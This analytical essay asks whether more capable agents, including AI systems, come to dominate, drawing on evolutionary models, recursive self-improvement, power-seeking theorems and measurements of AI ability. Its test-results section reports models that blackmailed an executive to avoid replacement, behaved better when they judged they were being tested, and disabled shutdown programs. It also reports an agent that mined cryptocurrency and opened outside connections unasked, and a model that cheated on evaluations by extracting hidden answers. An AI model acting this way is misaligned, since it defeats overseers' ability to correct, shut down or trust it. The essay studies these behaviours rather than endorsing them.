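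- investors differ in patience, as A and B do
- markets are incomplete, because overoptimistic investors can push prices so high that accurate investors choose to spend their money instead of saving it
- prices don't respond to what the investors do, in which case overconfident people can come to dominate
- prices reveal some of what informed investors have paid to find out, so that uninformed investors benefit too.

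The case for selection among firms is weaker. A firm that maximises its owners' expected profits pays out its spare money, so its reserves stay below a fixed level and a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones, because prices change as money moves between firms, and a method that was profitable at the old prices may lose money at the new ones.

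Even where the hypothesis holds, markets reward accuracy rather than intelligence, so an investor who guessed 60% would do as well as one who worked it out.

### Being right without being smart

Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, found much the same in games. He imagined a large population whose members play a game against random opponents. "Dumb" players always make the same move. "Smart-1" players know how the dumb players behave and respond sensibly. "Smart-2" players can also predict the smart-1 players, and so on. Each type reproduces according to how well it scores.

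Stahl found that whenever the population's play settled into a steady pattern, no level of smartness won. Stahl had expected that smarter players might take over, which would have justified economists' habit of assuming everyone is extremely clever. But dumb players who happened to make a good move did as well as the smartest, or as Stahl puts it, "being right is just as good as being smart". In Britain, for example, a driver who keeps left out of habit is as safe as one who works out what every other driver will do. If smarter players also need more resources to maintain their abilities, the smartest ones die out.

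Everyone in Stahl's model plays the same game forever, but intelligence is most useful when conditions change. Stahl replies to this objection that dumb players could evolve a fixed response to each of several games. They could not do this for an unlimited variety of games, and he accepts that they might then lose to players with some intelligence, though he doubts that more intelligence would always be better. He also could not rule out that ever smarter players would take over if smartness had no upper limit and play never settled down.

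Mohlin (2009) studied how people's models of other people's thinking evolve. Under plausible assumptions, several types of fairly unsophisticated thinkers survived together, which matches how people behave in experiments with unfamiliar games.

### Strategies that beat every opponent

An agent can win each contest and still fall behind overall. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none.

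In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered "extortion" strategies for playing this game many times against the same opponent. The extortioner cooperates with a certain probability that depends on what both players did in the last round. By choosing these probabilities carefully, the extortioner can force the average scores to satisfy

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1),

where s_X is the extortioner's score, s_Y is the opponent's, and χ is a number greater than 1 that the extortioner picks. If χ is 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as the opponent above the 1 point that both would get by always defecting. The opponent's best response is to cooperate every time, which earns them about 1.91 points a round and the extortioner about 3.73. The extortioner never scores less than the opponent.

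But two extortioners who meet get only 1 point each. In a population where everyone else always cooperates, extortioners spread while they are rare, but they meet each other more often as their numbers grow. With these payoffs, they stop spreading at about 44% of the population. They do worse against "tit for tat", a strategy that copies the opponent's last move. A tit-for-tat player always ends up with about the same average score as the opponent, and under the equation the scores can be equal only at 1 point each, so both players get about 1 point. Tit-for-tat players get 3 points from each other, so they drive the extortioners out.

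Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze simulated such populations in 2013 and found that extortion evolved into less coercive strategies. Extortioners could survive if they recognised one another and treated each other better than they treated outsiders, but Adami and Hintze expected opponents to evolve ways to counter this.

Copies of one AI system might recognise each other more reliably than animals can, for example by exchanging secret codes. Extortion is also more useful against a single rival, because the extortioner then only has to do better than that rival to come out ahead. Whether selfishness succeeds in these models depends on whom a player meets, whereas Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition among AI systems would favour selfish ones.

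### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

In all these models the losers can keep competing until they die out or run out of money. A party with a decisive strategic advantage could stop them much sooner, because its lead would be large enough for complete world domination.

Bostrom calls one possible result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI system. A party with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to form a singleton, and countries could form one by agreement even if none of them had ever had such an advantage. Once a singleton existed, it could prevent the copying and alliances that normally reduce a lead.

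Bostrom thinks that whether one AI project could get so far ahead depends on how its lead compares with the time the crucial improvements take. If an AI system went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, a project three months ahead of its rivals would finish before they started, but if the same improvement took twenty years, a three-month lead would hardly matter.

### When a lead in AI research widens

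The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow even as the machines doing the research get smarter.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this feedback would be strong enough to speed up progress by itself. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability. A simple version of their model, with the number of researchers and chips held constant, is

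dA/dt = cA^φ,

where c is a constant and φ measures the strength of the feedback. When φ is below 1, percentage growth slows as A rises. When φ is above 1, growth keeps speeding up, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

The value of φ also determines whether a lead shrinks or grows. Suppose one developer's A is twice its rival's, neither copies the other, and the rival starts out improving at a rate of 100% a year. After a year, the leader's A is 1.6 times its rival's if φ is 0.5, still twice its rival's if φ is 1, and 5.8 times its rival's if φ is 1.5. In the last case, the ratio exceeds 37 less than four months later.

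In each of these cases, the rival reaches the leader's starting point after 7 to 10 months and then follows the same path, so it does not fall further behind in time. A lag of a few months can therefore be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how much the leader achieves during it.

Real developers copy one another, which shortens the lag, but a leader may attract more investment and buy more chips, which lengthens it. Cunningham and colleagues think that if AI progress accelerated, even small differences in technical skill between developers could turn into large differences in power.

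### How strong is the feedback now?

To estimate the feedback, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. They reason as follows:

1. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points.
2. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort seems to bring about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
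3. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if those 6.5 points make AI research about 2.7 times as productive. That works out at about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching 15% would have required roughly a ninefold gain.

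The 9% is probably too high as an average, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers speed up only part of AI research. But recent points could have added more than the average. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

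Developers' own measurements have risen quickly:

- Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article.
- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
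- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.
- A chart that Willison describes shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

Most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their models improve. A company can write eight times as much code without making discoveries eight times as fast. The comparison of research decisions is more informative, but Anthropic ran it on its own models. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and AI labour, which would allow a much better estimate.

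### Why an acceleration might stop

Even if the feedback passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, overall efficiency could at most double, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches quickly and leave the higher ones to the person. In that case, a burst of easy improvements would be weak evidence that AI could make the difficult ones.

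AI researchers also need chips for experiments. In 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power went to the final training of its models, and most of the rest went to experiments. If better ideas are useless without more experiments, even brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for more chips. There is also evidence that some of the best algorithmic improvements work only in very large models, so developers may need more computing power to benefit from them.

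AI might also improve mainly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Those abilities could speed up AI research while business, politics and medicine changed much more slowly. A system that was superhuman at writing training code would not necessarily be good at gaining power.

The pace of AI progress doesn't show how strongly each improvement feeds into further ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this feedback with a reproduction number like the one for infectious diseases. At 0.5, each round of improvements leads to another half as large, and the total gain is twice the original one. At 0.9, the total is ten times the original. Above 1, each round is larger than the last. Progress can be very fast with a number below 1 if developers keep adding money and chips, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices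 an acceleration.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without attacking anyone. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce still more output. Davidson thinks growth would then keep speeding up, though he notes that most economists don't expect a big acceleration. He illustrates it with the equation

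Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. Larger economies grow faster under this equation. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%. By the time the larger group has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger group has 86% of the total. When the larger group has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

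Countries that trade grow together, so a country with a quarter of world output, such as the United States, could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another. It would first need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might raise its share that far. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

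No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many places. A country that stopped trading might temporarily lose two-thirds of its output. Davidson thinks a government might accept this loss if output were doubling every year or faster, because the economy would soon recover.

He takes the spread of technology more seriously. Other countries can buy products and take them apart, steal secrets, or train their own AI on answers from the leader's AI. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. For example, American AI might direct German workers building advanced robots in German factories, and those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that would make its own companies richer.

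Davidson concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely case is a group of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the country. Secrets might be easier to keep if AI systems did all the research, since few people would know anything worth leaking.

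A country that outgrew all others could still lose its lead. Once it had discovered everything useful, its growth would slow and others could catch up. It could keep its advantage even after others matched its technology if it had already claimed most of the solar energy that doesn't reach Earth, which is more than 99.9999999% of the sun's output. But a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of that energy.

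### Could a single company do it?

A company would find this much harder, though Davidson still considers it plausible. Even with a monopoly on advanced AI, it would need factories, machines and robots, which are worth about $400 trillion worldwide. If it acquired $1 trillion of these and had nine months before a rival caught up, its stock would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's. Davidson estimated that soon after AI matched human abilities, the stock would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would need eight to nine years. He now considers faster doubling more plausible, because a company might already have AI far beyond human level when it started building.

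Davidson leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that advanced AI could locate a rival's nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligent machine. But a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack while it still could, even if its fears were mistaken.

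## Would a more capable agent seek dominance, or could dominance arise unsought?

Countries and companies usually want to grow, so a lead in AI might tempt them to seek control. It is less clear that a machine would want control for itself. The second species argument assumes that machines will pursue large-scale goals that conflict with human ones, and some researchers think this confuses intelligence with ambition. Others reply that a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, or gain power without seeking it.

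### The case against a drive to dominate

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence gives an agent the means to reach a goal but doesn't supply the goal. They compare it to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. Natural selection gave animals their basic goals, and even very simple animals have an instinct to survive. Our primate ancestors were often violent, and intelligence helped individuals rise in rank, so people tend to assume that intelligence and the desire to dominate go together. AI systems did not evolve this way, so LeCun and Zador expect them to serve whatever goals people give them.

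LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that the desire to dominate is correlated more with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent, which fits the Swedish test scores fairly well.

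This is a good argument against the view that a clever machine must crave power. It is less convincing as a forecast that machines won't seek control, because the male elephants fight to get something they want, and a machine might likewise seek control to achieve some other goal.

The argument also assumes that developers can reliably choose a machine's goals. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was meant to win a boat race in a video game. Its developers rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Another system learned to pick up shields as protection from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

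### Power as a means to other goals

The main reply to LeCun and Zador is instrumental convergence. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) but disliked the word "drive", since most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they feel an urge to.

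Bostrom agrees with LeCun and Zador that intelligence doesn't determine goals. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it implies that a very intelligent machine could care only about calculating digits of pi. But such a machine would calculate more digits if it had more computers, and none if someone switched it off. Bostrom lists five things that would help with a wide range of goals: survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check that it had counted correctly, if nothing else seemed more worthwhile.

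He also says that acquiring extra resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks advanced technology or has equally powerful rivals. His argument therefore applies most strongly to a machine that is already far ahead of everyone else.

A machine with short-term goals would also have little use for extra resources. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* gives the example of someone in a timed chess game, who shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to play better. It also points out that a useful system need not pursue its goal by every available means. A system could run a shop's accounts well without looking for unusual ways to make the shop richer. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who help in unexpected ways. However, companies have a reason to build AI with longer-term goals, because much valuable work takes months or years.

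### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove part of this mathematically. In a simplified version of their example, a machine can shut down permanently, enter a left-hand room with one place to stay, or enter a right-hand room with two. It can't leave a room once inside, and its goal depends only on where it ends up.

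Suppose the four final places have four different rewards. There are 24 ways to assign them:

| Move | Final places available | Assignments that make it the best move |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 6 |
| Go left | 1 | 6 |
| Go right | 2 | 12 |

Three of the four places can be reached only if the machine stays on, and shutting down is best in only a quarter of the cases. The machine therefore usually chooses to stay on, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

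Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by taking any reward function and considering every way of rearranging its rewards among the places. Under certain conditions, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the move with more options as favour the move with fewer. In Pac-Man, for example, most of them favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few resemble the game's actual scoring.

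They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the most reward the machine can collect starting from s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the machine values reward one step later compared with reward now. E is the average over possible reward functions. If every reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, and the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the better of two random rewards.

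The result is not true by definition. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the state with more power is best for only a third of reward functions.

### Do the theorems apply to trained systems?

The theorems concern machines that always make the best possible choice and can see everything relevant, which no real system does. Turner and colleagues also say that designers try to specify good rewards, so some rearrangements are more likely than others. They only conjecture that machines would accumulate resources at others' expense.

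Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to include training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that a system learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and then faces a new situation in which it can avoid shutdown. Many goals fit the same training but lead to different choices in new situations. If training never covered the four places in the example, we could not infer from it which one the machine prefers, and we would be back to counting. Under some simplifying assumptions, Krakovna and Kramar prove that the system is likely to avoid shutdown.

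According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner himself has since argued that trained systems do not generally aim at reward. Training changes how a system behaves, and a system that gets high rewards need not aim at them. This makes it risky to apply a theorem about ideal reward-maximisers to real AI.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to predicting what a machine will do by counting its options. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. If Dreamland has ten places in the example above, it contains the best place in 10 cases out of 13. So either people could make most machines harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible machine would see that all ten places are much the same, in which case we can learn little from the number of options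 about what it will do. A defender of the counting argument can reply that real-world options differ in more important ways than the places in Dreamland do. That is plausible, but we need to know something about the machine's goals to know whether those differences matter to it.

Thorstad also doubts that a machine could easily have ended up with its goals in a different order. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that isn't just luck, because his upbringing shaped his values, as training shapes an AI system's.

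Even a machine that wants power may not want enough of it to endanger humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

Those comparisons assume that the machine would have scruples. As evidence that it would, Thorstad reports asking the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model can recognise what people would find acceptable, but not that it would reject the plan if it were running a laboratory.

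### If a machine's desires were random

Bostrom's argument is meant to work even if we know nothing about a machine's goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this by imagining a perfectly rational machine, Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In any single decision, she is as likely to prefer option A to option B as B to A. If she wants to bring you milk as soon as possible, for example, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

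With three or more options, however, Gallow finds that Sia is more likely to choose acts with predictable results. An act that could lead to many outcomes mixes some she likes with some she dislikes, so its expected value is usually near the average. An act with one certain outcome is more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities of an act's possible outcomes, the spread of its likely value to Sia is proportional to

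√(P₁² + P₂² + …).

This is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 0.5 for one with four equally likely outcomes. In one example with three acts, the most predictable has a 38% chance of being Sia's best choice, compared with 29% for the least predictable.

Gallow also finds that Sia tends to preserve her desires and to choose acts that give her more choices later, but finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. The preference for certainty could favour shutdown, because keeping a new and disruptive machine running might make the future less predictable. Gallow doesn't know which tendency would be stronger when keeping options open also leaves more to chance. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

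His results are compatible with the example of the rooms, where all four places are equally likely to be the machine's favourite but it can reach three of them only by staying on. The larger problem is that he assumes how much Sia likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes another. Real goals have patterns. For example, a system that wants a company to make money this year will probably want the same next year, and money would help in both. Bales and colleagues argue more generally that future systems will have particular goals, constrained by training and human intentions. What would serve most possible goals may therefore be irrelevant.

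### What trained models do in tests

Researchers can also put trained models in situations where power or survival would be useful. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had models handle email at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs.

The researchers designed the situation so that the model had few other ways to avoid replacement. In another version, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that it was in a test. The difference suggests that ordinary safety tests may make models look better behaved than they are. But what Claude wrote about the situation might have had little to do with what it believed.

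Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 some mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before the model finished. The model disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the program in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when they clearly told the model that shutdown took priority over the problems, so much of it may have come from conflicting instructions. Palisade later reported that several newer models sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to.

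Evidence that models seek resources without prompting is much rarer. At the end of 2025, developers at Alibaba reported that during training their programming agent, ROME, had used some of their processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside computer, though nobody had asked it to do either. The published account is short, however. Mining would not obviously have helped with the agent's programming tasks, so it may have been trying things out instead of following a plan.

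All these models date from 2025, and newer ones are more capable. As of September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still treats it as an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### How competition could select for influence

Machines could also gain power because of how people choose between them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems could meet all three conditions.

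Suppose one company makes a person approve every decision its AI makes, while a rival lets its AI act alone. If the rival is faster and cheaper, other companies will copy it or lose customers. AI systems that act alone then become more common, although none of them tried to spread. Systems that persuade users not to replace them would have a similar advantage. If Hendrycks is right, LeCun and Zador are wrong to think that AI will avoid the pressures that shaped animals.

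One objection is that people do the selecting. Farmers bred cattle to be docile, and companies have good reasons to choose obedient AI. Governments can also punish firms that use dangerous systems, which changes what competition rewards.

But selection by people can produce things they don't want. For centuries, rice farmers have weeded out barnyard grass but missed the plants that looked most like rice, so some barnyard grass now looks very much like rice when young. Developers who discard every AI system that looks dangerous might likewise end up with systems that only look safe. How often this happens will depend on how well they can inspect the systems they keep.

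### Losing influence without a takeover

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slower route in a 2019 essay. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure, so AI would improve faster at those than at what people care about. If a police force used AI to reduce reported crimes, the AI could do so by discouraging victims from reporting them. A single bad measure is easy to correct, but Christiano worries that if AI pursued such targets throughout society, people would gradually lose the ability to understand what had gone wrong and fix it.

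People often notice when a measure stops working, and they could use AI to find better ones. The danger is greatest where a mistake takes decades to show and many people profit from it in the meantime.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI could replace people in most of these roles, leaders would have less reason to listen to the public. People's losses of economic and political influence could also reinforce each other, because companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that suited them. This could happen even if each step were voluntary and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

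Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of what happens when a government depends less on its people's work. Several Gulf monarchies get most of their revenue from oil and gas instead of taxing their citizens' incomes. They provide generous services but give citizens little say in government. Norway also became rich from oil, but it was already a stable democracy when it found it, and it has remained one. Institutions can therefore survive this change, at least for decades, though Norway still needs its people for most other things.

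Critics also point out that people could continue to own companies and vote after they stopped working, as pensioners do now. AI systems loyal to their users could warn them and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a person or country that slowed down to protect human influence could lose out to others that did not. Workers who expect to retire one day also have a reason to protect pensioners, and a society without workers would lack that protection.

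This route is less like dominance over other agents than it first appears, because people could lose control without any machine or person deciding outcomes for them, much as nobody controls a traffic jam.

### Would stronger agents leave weaker ones alone?

A more hopeful view is that powerful agents rarely have a reason to attack weaker ones. People ignore most plankton, swim away from jellyfish and keep bees for honey and pollination. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and usually leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because the rodents are easier to catch there. Greater ability makes it easier to overpower others, but also to avoid them or cooperate with them, so ability alone doesn't predict hostility.

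But species can also suffer when nobody is hostile to them. The baiji, a dolphin that lived only in China's Yangtze River, died mainly in fishing gear meant for other animals, while boats and dams damaged its habitat. A survey in 2006 found none. The dolphins and the people depended on the same river. Plankton and jellyfish have been safer, partly because most live where people want little. Humans and AI systems would share land, electricity and computer networks, so people would be more like the baiji than like plankton.

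Being useful to a more capable species doesn't guarantee safety either. People in India relied on vultures to clear away dead cattle, which helped limit disease. In the 1990s, farmers began giving their cattle a painkiller, diclofenac, and accidentally poisoned the vultures that ate the carcasses. The white-rumped vulture declined by more than 99% before scientists found the cause, and India banned the drug for animals in 2006.

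A much more intelligent agent might foresee such accidents, but it would also have to care about avoiding them. Mountain gorillas now number just over 1,000, more than in the 1980s, because governments and conservation groups protect them. But people still decide how much forest the gorillas have.

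## Are today's AI systems turning ability into influence?

So far, people decide what work AI systems do, just as they decide how much forest gorillas have. If ability easily turns into influence, this should be changing, because AI systems have become far more capable in the past few years. Researchers have measured both what these systems can do and how much they change people's opinions, companies' output and a small shop's bank balance.

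### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures ability by the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. The length is the time a human expert needs for the task, however long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

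1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and a larger β means the agent's success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with an 8-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 2-hour task and a 50% chance of completing an 8-hour task.

The curve averages over very different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

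An 8-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a day's work in any job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people whose times METR used to measure task length knew no more about each project than a new employee would, so an experienced employee would often be faster.

### Why the latest horizons are unreliable

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every four months, or grows about eightfold each year. But METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and since May 2026 it has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

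Cheating makes the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
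|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

Even reliable horizons are hard to compare. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time doesn't have to mean steady progress.

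METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that the horizon is still growing exponentially for some abilities, but that models do worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

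The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI, and finds much shorter horizons for real research tasks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. But people who rely on AI at work have to deal with the harder tasks too, so Naam's figures are probably a better guide to AI's influence.

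### AI against debate champions

An AI system that could persuade people better than anyone else might gain influence without controlling anything directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned AI system or human persuader, without being told which it was. Afterwards, they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

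The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The results, in points on the 100-point scale, were:

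| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and none matched the AI average.

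### Why AI was more persuasive

AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than the coached debaters.

AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when researchers slowed it down. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. The total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

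These results are therefore better evidence for the value of speed than of deeper reasoning, although AI still needed a lot of knowledge to produce dozens of relevant claims on any of ten topics. The design may have widened the usual gap in speed, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

### From opinions to donations

In the fourth experiment, AI competed against 18 canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

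Most of these effects did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

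Reach is another limit. If a political campaign got a tenth of all voters to have one of these conversations, and they responded like the participants, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points some months later. Even that would be hard to achieve, because the participants were paid volunteers and most voters would not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with an unfamiliar chatbot. People who talk to the same chatbot every day could be easier to influence, but the experiments did not test repeated conversations.

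### More code, but not more use

AI should have changed output most in software, since that is what AI agents do best. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They compared how many commits, or saved changes to a project, developers made after they started using AI with the number made by similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total rise to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

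Releases, the finished versions that other people can install, rose by only about 30%. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and take responsibility for it. Similarly, Claude wrote the code for the translation of Bun in days, but an official release took much longer.

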